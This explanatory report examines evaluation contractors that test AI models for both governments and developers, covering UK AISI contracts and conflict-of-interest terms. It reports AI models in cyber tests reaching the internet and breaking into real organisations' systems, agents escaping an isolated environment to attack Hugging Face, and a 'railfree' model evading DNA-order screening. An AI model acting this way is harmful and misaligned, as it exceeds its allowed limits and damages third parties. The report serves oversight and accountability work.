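# Private AI Evaluation Contractors That Work for Both Governments and Frontier Developers

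## Why governments and AI developers hire the same testers

Evaluation contractors are private firms or nonprofits that design or run tests of AI models for clients. Some clients are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Others are governments, which want to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers need to know the same thing before they release a model, and few organisations can test for it, so governments and developers often hire the same testers. A government that relies on a contractor's findings about a company's model therefore has reason to ask what obligations the contractor has to that company. This would matter more if states ever agreed to ban AI help with weapons and had to vouch to one another for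 their own developers.

SecureBio, a US nonprofit that works on biological risk, builds biological tests for governments and also assesses models for OpenAI before their public release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a model that OpenAI released to a limited set of organisations on 26 June 2026. For the test, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biological questions and supplied a second, "railfree" version of the model that does not refuse requests. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's four tests of biological knowledge. On most attempts, the railfree version also found a way past a screening program of the kind that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders, although specialists already knew of the method and it would be inconvenient in practice.

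### What the tester decides

A dangerous-capability test has six parts: a threat model, a set of tasks, elicitation, a threshold, a written finding and a decision to publish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, set out its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a useful guide to most of these parts.

The threat model describes who might misuse the model and how. The tester chooses the imagined attacker, and that choice affects the result. If the imagined attacker is a novice, AISI wants prompts that reflect a novice's limited experience, ideally copied from recorded sessions with such users. The tester also chooses which steps of the attack to test. AISI found that performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of how much the model would help in another.

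Testers can't safely ask a model to help cause a disaster, so they often use proxies, and someone has to judge whether success on a proxy would mean anything in a real laboratory or on a live network. AISI uses question sets that software marks automatically, and "agent" tests in which the model works through a long task with tools, often to find a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. It also has experts probe the model by hand. Its most direct method is the uplift study, which measures how much a model adds to someone's ability to do harm by comparing people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies are slow and hard to design, so AISI reserves them for the most worrying cases and starts with automated tests that take one to two weeks, including reporting. AISI has left open how often the automated tests miss dangers that uplift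 studies would catch.

The tester also decides what to compare the scores with. In its earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio compared the model with human specialists, many of whom had answered only part of each test. On one 96-question test, the model beat every specialist except one, who had answered only two questions.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full ability. Testers rewrite prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, connect it to software tools and try to break its safeguards. They largely decide how hard to try, and a half-hearted attempt produces a reassuring result even if nobody falsifies anything. The DNA-screening task shows how wide the gap can be. The release version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused it outright, while the railfree version set a new record. However, a tester who tunes prompts on the same questions used for the final score will overstate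 the model's ability, so AISI uses separate questions for tuning and scoring. AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to achieve everything a determined user might.

A test score means little until someone decides how high is too high. AISI wants to define in advance which results would cross a threshold, and it thinks governments have a significant role in setting thresholds. OpenAI sets the thresholds for its own models. Under its Preparedness Framework, it chose to treat the August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. When GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life-sciences model, met the same threshold in biology and chemistry, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards. Outside testers supply evidence for these decisions, but the developer makes them.

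The tester also decides how to word its findings. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026, and three of its experts spent about 22 hours in conversation with the model. They reported that it regularly steered dangerous questions towards safer answers, but added that they had not systematically tried to break the safeguards and could not say whether a highly motivated user would succeed. A less careful tester could have left out that caveat. AISI partly limits this discretion by drafting the form of its report, including the kind of headline statement to expect, before it starts work on the model.

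Testers' practices vary most at the last step, publication. SecureBio's published principles let developers read its reports in advance and point out confidential business information, but not redact results for being unfavourable. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio published its finding that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks by themselves, tested the same model under more restrictive terms. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Readers can't tell from the post whether OpenAI used this power.

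*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who grant access to non-public information typically do so through one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper's many contributors include staff of two evaluation contractors, METR and Apollo Research, so this account comes partly from people who work in the field.

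### Why so few organisations can do it

The work requires an unusual mix of skills. The three SecureBio experts who questioned GPT-5.5 had a combined 36 years of hands-on experience in virology and microbiology, and a cyber test needs people with comparable experience of attacking computer systems. Both kinds of test also need people who know how to get the best performance from a language model, and developers compete hard to hire them.

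Secrecy further reduces the number of eligible testers. According to the UK AI Security Institute, detailed threat models often require highly sensitive information about how harm could be caused and who might cause it, which governments normally share only with people who hold a security clearance. The institute divides its staff into groups, each with a list of named members, and gives each main AI company and each pre-release exercise a code name.

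Access to models is the scarcest resource in testing. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer allows it, and a good test requires more than ordinary use of the model. AISI asks for a version that doesn't refuse requests, the ability to turn off safeguards and train the model further, and regular discussions with the company's own testing team. A contractor that developers already trust with this access is attractive to a government. A rule that testers must never have dealt with a developer would exclude many of the people who know how to do the job.

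The UK government was already working with developers' testers in 2023. That June, Ian Hogarth took over as chair of what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new team inside the science ministry. The ministry had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. In its first report that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, since companies otherwise risked "marking their own homework". The report also announced the Taskforce's first six outside partners. One was ARC Evals, the nonprofit that later became METR, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Another was the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the firm's work for the Taskforce, had earlier led the safety evaluation of the coding model Codex while at OpenAI. The other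 four were the research institute RAND, the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project and Redwood Research.

By 30 October the list had grown to eleven. The additions were Advai, the London AI company Faculty, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and OpenMined, which builds software for controlled access to data and models. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called recruitment its hardest challenge and conceded that it could not compete with industry on pay. By then the prime minister had announced that the Taskforce's work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

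*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes three alternatives to partnering with contractors: a government can write the tests itself, pay third parties through grants, or leave the work to the AI companies. The paper lists conflicts of interest among the main difficulties when companies assess their own models. Hiring a contractor reduces that difficulty, but by less if the contractor also works for the companies.

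### Test reports, certificates and a ban that does not exist

A test report records what a tester found in one version of a model, with particular tools, over a particular period. A certificate is a promise about the model itself, for example that it is safe or that it lacks some ability. The UK AI Security Institute regards the science as "too nascent" for such certificates. A tester who gets a model to complete a dangerous task has shown that the model can do it, but a failed attempt shows only that this tester could not get it to do so with the access and time they had. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 paper on how states might police limits on AI research, treats setting an upper bound on an AI's capabilities as not currently feasible.

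Brundage and colleagues want outside audits to offer more than this, and they grade audits on four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the first level. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any materially significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now, for both technical and organisational reasons.

A further step is certification between states, in which a state formally declares to other states that its developers comply with an agreed ban. If states banned AI help with weapons, it is not obvious what each would certify. They might certify that no model from their developers can give significant uplift towards a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, or towards a serious cyberattack. The international debate on "red lines" for AI leans this way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in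 Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the debate focuses largely on capabilities, and that developers would have to demonstrate before release that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability. Tests cannot establish that a model lacks a capability. Some current models might fail such a rule anyway, since SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses.

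A state could instead certify that safeguards keep dangerous help away from the public. That claim is easier to test but holds only until someone breaks the safeguards. Or it could certify only that its developers followed a procedure, submitting their models to the agreed tests and acting on the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes regular tests of frontier models for risks to international security among the rules that other states might be able to verify. Of these certifications, the procedural one is the only one a state could honestly sign with today's methods, but it would reassure other states the least.

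Older arms-control treaties dealt with physical objects that inspectors could measure or visit. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by measuring neutrons, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that AI has no comparable measurement. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel because it reaches private companies. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States passed a law in 1998 to make American entities comply, and the convention requires inspection of every chemical weapons production facility, of which states have declared 97. For an AI model, the closest thing to a measurement is the contractor's test, which depends on the judgements that went into it.

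As of late November 2026, there appears to be no international ban on AI help with weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) calls the Biological Weapons Convention a "comprehensive prohibition", but the convention covers the weapons themselves. It binds 189 states and, as Prior notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026), has no independent inspection body. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that calls for international agreements on AI and biological weapons had increased after researchers used AI to design new viruses, but it saw little interest in formal agreements.

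The United States and China have moved a little closer on testing. Before their leaders met in November, the US Treasury secretary said the two countries would work out how to share methods for testing advanced AI, though VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) adds that a planned mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents was not yet operational. At the meeting, the leaders reached an understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions, but it was not included in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November without binding rules, the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported.

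### Three kinds of conflict

A conflict of interest is a financial or other tie that could bias a tester's judgement or reasonably appear to. Appearance matters a good deal when the audience is another state, because it cannot inspect the contractor itself.

Money is the most obvious tie between testers and developers. A developer may be paying for a test or deciding whom to hire for the next one. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and takes nothing from others. It discloses which arrangement applies and accepts no funding that depends on the results, so a company can't pay it for a favourable finding. The wish to be invited back is harder to remove. Testers have it even when they aren't paid, because they have much less to sell without access to unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms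 that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

Informational conflicts arise because a contractor learns one client's secrets while working for another. If a government's test questions reach a developer, the developer can train its model on them, making the scores meaningless. A shared tester can also leak one developer's information to its rivals. To address the first danger, SecureBio keeps a holdout set of questions that it shares with no one outside the organization. It compares each model's results on those questions with the model's results on the rest, and gives developers only summary statistics so that they cannot work out which tasks to train for. The UK AI Security Institute has a related concern about running tests on a developer's own systems, and mentions guarantees that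 the developer will not log them.

The third kind of conflict is personal, as in Khlaaf's route from OpenAI to Trail of Bits. Paul Christiano, who sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, had run a team at OpenAI and co-founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals. He was therefore advising a government body that had his own organisation's testers as a partner. Nothing suggests that either Khlaaf or Christiano acted improperly, and a Taskforce without any former OpenAI staff would have known less about OpenAI's models. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction. The Frontier AI Taskforce promised that its appointments would follow the ministry's conflict-of-interest policy and the usual government rules on later employment. Those rules apply to individuals, and neither of the Taskforce's 2023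 progress reports sets out an equivalent for partner organisations.

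## The UK institute's contracts with Pattern Labs and Faculty

AISI buys outside testing work through its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Any conditions the government set for partner organisations that also worked for developers would most likely be in these contracts. DSIT posts award notices on two websites, Contracts Finder and Find a Tender, and sometimes attaches a redacted copy of the contract. The notices are short and contain mistakes, but they show much of what AISI bought from two of its early suppliers, Pattern Labs and Faculty, and roughly what it agreed to pay.

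### Three contracts with Pattern Labs

Pattern Labs, a US security company that later renamed itself Irregular, held its first contract with AISI from 1 February to 25 April 2024. DSIT (2024) described the work only as "Cyber Evaluation, Safeguarding Analysis and Advisory work" and first valued it at £195,434. On 8 April, DSIT amended the notice, changing the end date and raising the value by exactly 50% to £293,151, but left the old figure in the award section of the same page. In a parallel notice, *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024), DSIT recorded that it had received one tender and had not called for others because, for technical reasons, the services could "only be supplied by Pattern Labs".

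Two bigger contracts followed, each for different work, so it is safe to add their values together. They could be mistaken for one contract entered twice, because both ran from 17 September 2024 to 16 June 2025 and their values differ by only £875. But DSIT gave them different reference numbers and closed bidding for them on different days in June. BidStats, a site that republishes procurement notices, lists one as *Accessible Cyber Attacks Evaluations and Research* (2024) and the other as *AI Specific Attacks and Safeguards* (2024).

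The first contract, worth £459,000, was for misuse tests. According to DSIT (2024), Pattern Labs had to plan a "comprehensive suite" of tests for abilities that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and explain why the suite was comprehensive. It then had to write the tests and advise on how to use them. AISI could also ask the company for its opinion of other tests the ministry produced.

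The second contract, worth £459,875, was for work on attacks against models' safeguards and defences against them. DSIT (2024) expected a research team that would meet an AISI researcher once a week. It also listed data sets of requests that a model should refuse, such as requests to write malicious code. The initial term was six months, with an option to extend it by three.

The two contracts total £918,875, and the spring contract brings the sum to about £1.2 million. DSIT agreed to these amounts but may have paid less, because the dates for the safeguards contract include the optional extension.

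PublicTechnology, a news site that covers government technology, quoted the safeguards contract in more detail. Pattern Labs was to attack systems including the OpenAI system behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 2. It would probably try prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to the model, either directly or inside material it reads. Other likely methods were poisoning training data and training a finished model further until its defences failed. The contract covered attackers who wanted help with crimes, up to and including those involving chemical and biological weapons. It excluded more common attacks, such as those meant to steal users' data.

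Pattern Labs was also selling to developers, or at least trying to. "We enable labs to push the frontier of technology," the company wrote on its website, explaining that it gave them confidence that nobody was misusing or stealing their work. Neither DSIT's notices nor PublicTechnology's report names any of these labs, and the company's LinkedIn profile still described it as "operating in stealth mode". A reader in 2024 could not have told whether OpenAI, Google or Meta was paying Pattern Labs, which the government had hired to attack their systems.

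This matters more for some of the work than for the rest. If Pattern Labs found a new attack for AISI and warned the developer, the developer could fix the weakness and the public would be safer. AISI sees giving developers that kind of feedback as part of its job. The data sets of forbidden requests and the misuse tests in the other contract are more sensitive, because both would lose their value if a developer trained a model on them.

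### Awards without competition

DSIT described other organisations besides Pattern Labs as the only possible supplier. It used the same sentence, with the name changed, for Faculty in *AI Safety Research Services*, for Trail of Bits in *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024) and for Gryphon Scientific in *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024). It did the same for FutureHouse, a San Francisco research organisation, in a notice with the price in place of a title (DSIT, 2024). In late 2025 it gave a shorter version of the same reason for hiring SaferAI, a Paris group, in a notice headed *Justification* (2025).

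| Supplier | Date of contract | Work | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 5 September 2023 | AI safety research | £487,325 |
| Trail of Bits | 1 January 2024 | Tests of safety guardrails | £255,600 |
| FutureHouse | 18 January 2024 | Biological tests of models with tools | £235,084 |
| Gryphon Scientific | 23 January 2024 | Analysis and research for AISI | £267,618 |
| Pattern Labs | 9 February 2024 | Cyber tests, safeguards and advice | £195,434, later £293,151 |
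| SaferAI | 2 October 2025 | Review of AISI's risk-assessment methods | £63,543 |

The 2023 and early 2024 awards relied on a provision of the Public Contracts Regulations 2015 for cases where "competition is absent for technical reasons". DSIT never said what those reasons were, though the claim that competition was absent is plausible for a new institute that needed tests quickly in a field with few testers. Within six weeks, DSIT named one company as the only possible supplier of tests of "guardrails" and another as the only possible supplier of "safeguarding analysis", which sound like much the same thing. The full specifications may have been very different, but the one-line descriptions don't show whether they were.

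DSIT awarded the two Pattern Labs contracts of September 2024 through a different route, a dynamic purchasing system. This is a list of suppliers that the government has already admitted. A ministry can run a small competition among them or buy directly from one. The notices include both options in their standard description and don't indicate which one DSIT used.

In early 2024, by its own account, DSIT had no one else to hire, but by the summer of 2025 AISI had plenty of companies to choose from. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) recorded 18 tenders, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms, for tests of models' cyber skills and their ability to act alone. DSIT gave 70% of the marks for quality, 20% for price and 10% for social value. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, won a contract worth an initial £2.5 million and up to £5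 million, which is more than four times the value of all three Pattern Labs contracts. Some of the 18 bidders may have been weak, and some may have had developers as clients too. Still, a buyer with 18 offers is in a position to ask each bidder which developers it works for.

Rethink Priorities had already won an £817,500 contract to write hidden-flag tests, which AISI wanted to keep private. DSIT's *Order Form* (2024) shows that Crystal Peak was a key subcontractor. This complicates any conflict check, because the organisation that signs the contract may not be the one that writes the tests.

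SaferAI's contract was far smaller, but it raises a question about independence from AISI, which was paying for a review of its own methods. SaferAI's was the only tender DSIT received for the contract.

Other suppliers were less directly involved in testing. In October 2024 DSIT hired Smarter Society for £2.3 million to administer a fund that would "massively increase" AISI's stock of outside tests. DSIT (2025) published the contract notice only in October 2025, more than six months after the contract had ended, and the notice does not name the fund's recipients. RAND Europe, part of RAND, one of the Taskforce's first partners, got a contract for monitoring AI risks in critical infrastructure, which DSIT (2026) valued at £348,959.

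AISI still awards contracts without competition, but it has begun to announce them beforehand. When it needed Avella Security to continue providing security and programme support in June 2026, DSIT (2026) published a transparency notice on 16 June and the award notice on 22 June. That gave competitors and journalists only six days to object, but in 2024 the public did not learn of such contracts until DSIT had made its choice.

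### Faculty and OpenAI

Faculty was one of the first companies to work for the Taskforce. Contracts Finder (2023) lists Faculty's £487,325 contract as running from 5 September to 3 November 2023. The listing justifies the contract by "a unique capability Faculty have" but doesn't name the capability. The notice links to the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted that November.

A year later Faculty won a more sensitive contract, to map the defences of certain closed-source AI systems, whose developers keep the underlying model private, and the ways attackers might get past them. AISI would use the results in its threat models. DSIT (2024) advertised a range of £298,000 to £900,000 and awarded £298,630 for work from 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025. DSIT said the winner would be "a significant strategic collaborator". It published a second notice for the same contract, listed on BidStats as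 *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), so the sum is easy to count twice.

Faculty had business with OpenAI while the mapping work was under way. In January 2025 the Guardian reported that Faculty resold other companies' models, "notably from OpenAI", rather than building its own, and advised government and industry on how to use them (Jolly, 2025, *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech*). A year later The Stack (2026) listed OpenAI among Faculty's customers, alongside the National Health Service and the Ministry of Defence. OpenAI therefore appears to have been both a supplier and a client of Faculty.

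DSIT did not publish the list of closed systems that Faculty had to map, but it probably included OpenAI's, which were among the most widely used. If so, AISI was relying on Faculty to describe the weak points of a product that Faculty earned money from selling. There were reasonable grounds for this, since a reseller that has worked with a product for years and helped clients install it should know more about its defences than a newcomer would. AISI also did not ask Faculty to judge whether any system was safe. But omissions could still have biased the survey, and AISI would have had trouble spotting them because it had commissioned the survey to get information it lacked.

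Digital Watch's *Faculty AI develops AI for military drones* reported that critics, including Green Party members, had raised concerns about possible conflicts of interest over Faculty's government contracts and its work with OpenAI and defence companies. The report does not describe any AISI test that went wrong because of such a conflict.

Accenture (2026) announced on 16 March 2026 that it had completed its purchase of Faculty, on undisclosed terms. Marc Warner, Faculty's co-founder and chief executive, also became Accenture's chief technology officer, and more than 400 Faculty staff joined a group of about 784,000. The mapping contract had ended a year earlier, so the sale did not create a conflict during that work. But anything Faculty's staff had learned about AISI's threat models went with them to a new owner with many more clients. A conflict check at signing would not have caught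 this. AISI would need contracts that require suppliers to report a change of owner and to keep its information secret after the contract ends.

### What the published contracts contain

DSIT has released the order forms for several of these purchases. Each short form lists the supplier, dates, price and any special terms, and incorporates the government's standard terms by reference. If AISI had wanted a rule about developer clients, it would most naturally have put it in the special terms.

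DSIT's *Order Form* (2024) for Faculty's mapping work lists no special terms and has no section on conflicts of interest. It names two key subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa, without explaining what either would do. Although the work was about how to defeat the defences of commercial AI systems, the form omits the optional security schedule and links to the government's general security policy instead. Rethink Priorities' form includes the security schedule, but its special terms cover only insurance and a break clause that DSIT wanted for budget reasons.

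DSIT's *Order Form* for Trail of Bits has "N/A" under special terms. DSIT blacked out the subject, date, length and price, mostly under section 43 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects commercial interests. The remaining text shows that Trail of Bits did work for the ministry and reported on it every week.

DSIT's *Order Form* (2024) for a second Faculty contract, dated 20 December 2024, redacts the subject and the price. It also redacts the start and end dates, under section 40 of the Act, which is meant for personal information. The special terms are still readable. AISI owns whatever Faculty develops under the contract. Faculty gets a permanent licence to use the material, as long as it tells AISI beforehand, and AISI can refuse with "reasonable justification".

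If Faculty wrote a set of test questions for AISI and then wanted to use them in work for OpenAI, this clause would require it to ask AISI, which could refuse. The clause covers the material but not what Faculty's staff remember. It also relies on Faculty to ask permission, and AISI would find it hard to detect a breach. Even so, it is the closest thing to a firewall in any of these forms. The mapping contract and the Trail of Bits and Rethink Priorities forms have no similar clause.

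The schedules and standard terms cover everything else. The second Faculty form and the Trail of Bits form list only the supplier's fee as commercially sensitive, so on the face of these documents the named secret belongs to the contractor, not to AISI. General duties on secrecy and conflicts of interest would have to come from the government's Core Terms, which all four forms incorporate. Crown Commercial Service's *Core Terms* (2021), a slightly later version than the forms use, is written for government suppliers of many kinds. Terms this general can require a supplier to avoid conflicts, but they don't specify whether a testing company's contract with OpenAI counts as one.

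The Pattern Labs contracts are harder to judge. DSIT attached a redacted copy of the safeguards contract to its notice. PublicTechnology quoted at length from its text on the attacks, the targets and the weekly meetings, but did not report whether Pattern Labs could also work for the owners of the systems it was attacking.

AISI did write a conflict clause for another supplier, the law firm Dentons, which it hired in May 2024. DSIT's *Order Form* (2024) for that contract has a section headed "Management of Conflict of Interest". For each task, AISI and Dentons must agree how to handle conflicts and any confidential information that might cause a conflict later. DSIT redacted a further special term on conflicts. The clause may come more from the legal profession than from AISI, because law firms have long experience of clients with opposing interests and the framework through which AISI hired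 Dentons already had rules for such conflicts. But the same method would suit testers. Before each new test, AISI could ask whether the contractor was working for the model's developer and settle what the contractor's staff could see.

The gap is awkward because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argued in its post on its methods that third-party tests "will often have legitimacy through their independence and absence of conflicts of interest". It counted governments among the third parties, which is fair, since AISI doesn't sell models or depend on developers for its income. It added that this independence extends to choosing which risks to test for.

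Pattern Labs' £459,000 contract was partly about choosing what to test. It is unclear from the notice who picked the priority capabilities, but Pattern Labs had to plan the set of tests and justify the claim that nothing important was missing. A company with developers as clients was therefore helping to decide what the government would look for in developers' models. AISI's researchers could overrule it, and they may have done so often. But AISI was hiring Pattern Labs because it had too few people with the relevant skills, so outsiders who rely on AISI's independence have to trust that its researchers were able to overrule the company in practice.

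DSIT had a chance to set a common rule in January 2025, when it consulted suppliers on a single framework for AISI's outside research, worth an estimated £19.5 million over three years. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) said bidders would need a government cybersecurity certificate and would have to protect sensitive official material. It did not mention work for AI developers, although it left detailed security terms for later tender documents.

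## Irregular's test failures in 2026 and who was told

By 2026 Pattern Labs had renamed itself Irregular, and its publicly known clients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Between July and September that year, all four confirmed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during Irregular's tests. The test environment had mistakenly given the models internet access. Irregular told the developers within days of learning about the problem, while the public heard about it in stages over seven weeks. There is no public record of whether Irregular told its government clients.

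### Irregular's business

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023. According to Calcalist, they approached leading AI companies and offered to help with hard security problems before charging. They soon dealt directly with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed his company's agreement himself. This suggests that Irregular was already working with developers when it won its two larger UK contracts in September 2024, though it is unclear when each developer became a paying client. In Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026), Nevo said OpenAI and Google had become clients over the past year. But Sequoia Capital, one of Irregular's main investors, had already described the company as working "side-by-side" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

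In September 2025 Irregular raised $80 million in a round led by Sequoia and Redpoint Ventures, at a valuation of $450 million according to ComplexDiscovery. Its three known contracts with the UK institute were worth about £1.2 million in total. Irregular's revenue is not public, but its investors presumably expected more business from AI companies than from government institutes. Sequoia based its pitch on the "unprecedented access" that Irregular got by working inside the developers' labs.

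Irregular is small given how much its clients rely on it. The Indian Express reported roughly 45 employees in August 2026, and Nevo said 50 in September. In a typical test, Irregular instructs a model to attack a target inside a sandbox, a closed computer environment that is often cut off from the internet. It scores the model's performance and then recommends safeguards to the developer. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's account of the failures, describes running at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, on the new model and at least one other for comparison. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to do this.

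Nevo also told Globes that Irregular was helping to train developers' models to make them safer. If it tests a model it helped to train, it is partly assessing its own work. Nevo did not say whether this ever happens, and a government hiring Irregular would want to ask.

### How the tests failed

Irregular built its exercises around fictional companies with simulated networks. Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and OpenAI's models had the same information. In a small fraction of runs, the models got online, came across real organisations and broke into their systems. In one scenario, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website.

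Anthropic's cases are the best documented. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into outside systems, affecting three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, 15 outside computers ran harmful code that a model had put online. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

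The other three developers have published much less. OpenAI (2026) described a single affected website, whose name matched the fictional target's. Meta said its models had breached one outside organisation in a similar way and promised a full report. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's model, Gemini, entered three companies' systems in May. Google's head of security engineering said the model had stopped in all three instances. Google has not released records that would let outsiders check this.

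In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's own testing. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) wrongly lists that attack among the incidents involving Irregular. OpenAI has said that the two matters are separate. The agents had to break out of an isolated environment to attack Hugging Face, while the models in Irregular's tests used a connection that somebody had left open.

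It is not entirely clear who was responsible for the misconfiguration. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that Irregular accepted part of the responsibility for its internet settings, but also pointed to a setup in its customers' software that had disrupted communication between the companies. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* reported that in early November Lahav attributed the failure to human error and time pressure. The time pressure is believable, since Irregular's usual turnaround is two or three days and a tester that depends on developers for work may find it hard to ask them for more time.

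### The order in which people found out

Anthropic, not Irregular, found the problem by searching its records for similar incidents after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. The dates below for Meta's statement, Irregular's report and Anthropic's fourth incident come from Effort's article *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), which is hostile to Irregular but useful for its chronology.

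| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Anthropic |
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents takes place | Anthropic |
| May | Gemini enters the systems of three companies | The Business Times |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic halts its cyber tests and finds three incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and starts contacting the affected organisations | Anthropic |
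| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular notifies Google and Meta | The Business Times |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first report | Anthropic |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its report | OpenAI |
| By 6 August | Meta confirms its incident | Effort |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account | Effort |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses its fourth incident | Effort |
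| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents after a newspaper report | The Business Times |

Anthropic discovered the problem in late July, about six months after the first known break-in, in January. Neither Irregular nor any of the developers had noticed it before then, and the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed either. The January break-in itself came to light only in August or later. Lahav said in November that the problem "was solved during the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day Irregular learned of it, because the incidents had been going on for months by then.

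Irregular notified OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. According to Calcalist, Meta learned of its own incident only because Irregular told it.

The public waited longest to learn about the breaches involving Google's Gemini. Google had known about them since the end of July but did not think they required public disclosure because, it told the Guardian, Gemini had not damaged the three companies affected. It said it had made sure those companies knew. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. This was about four months after they took place and 50 days after Anthropic's first report. Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen to publish about similar incidents, so what the public learned depended on each developer's view of what was worth reporting.

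Google's silence also makes part of Irregular's account misleading. Irregular wrote on 14 August that it had timed its report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google was one of them and had not commented publicly. Further down, Irregular wrote more carefully that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. Irregular may have considered Google's process complete because Google had decided not to go public. But a reader of the summary would have concluded that every affected developer had commented publicly.

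### One issue or several

In August, Irregular traced the incidents to "a single evaluation scenario" and wrote that the developers' disclosures did not describe materially separate incidents. It gave the same answer in September, when Google's case became public.

If Irregular meant the open internet connection, it was largely right, because all four developers' models got online in tests that Irregular ran. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) concluded that the story was mostly about how AI companies manage a supplier, and much less about the companies losing control of their models.

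The claim about a single scenario is harder to defend. Anthropic reported that its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario, and only one involved the shared name. Irregular's report dealt mainly with that one and did not mention the scenario in which harmful code reached 15 outside computers, although Anthropic had described it two weeks earlier.

Irregular has also refused to say how many incidents there were. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, an article for the cybersecurity news site The Record, Martin (2026) asked the company whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had experienced the problem. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and they could not "go into further details". Irregular had already told Google by then.

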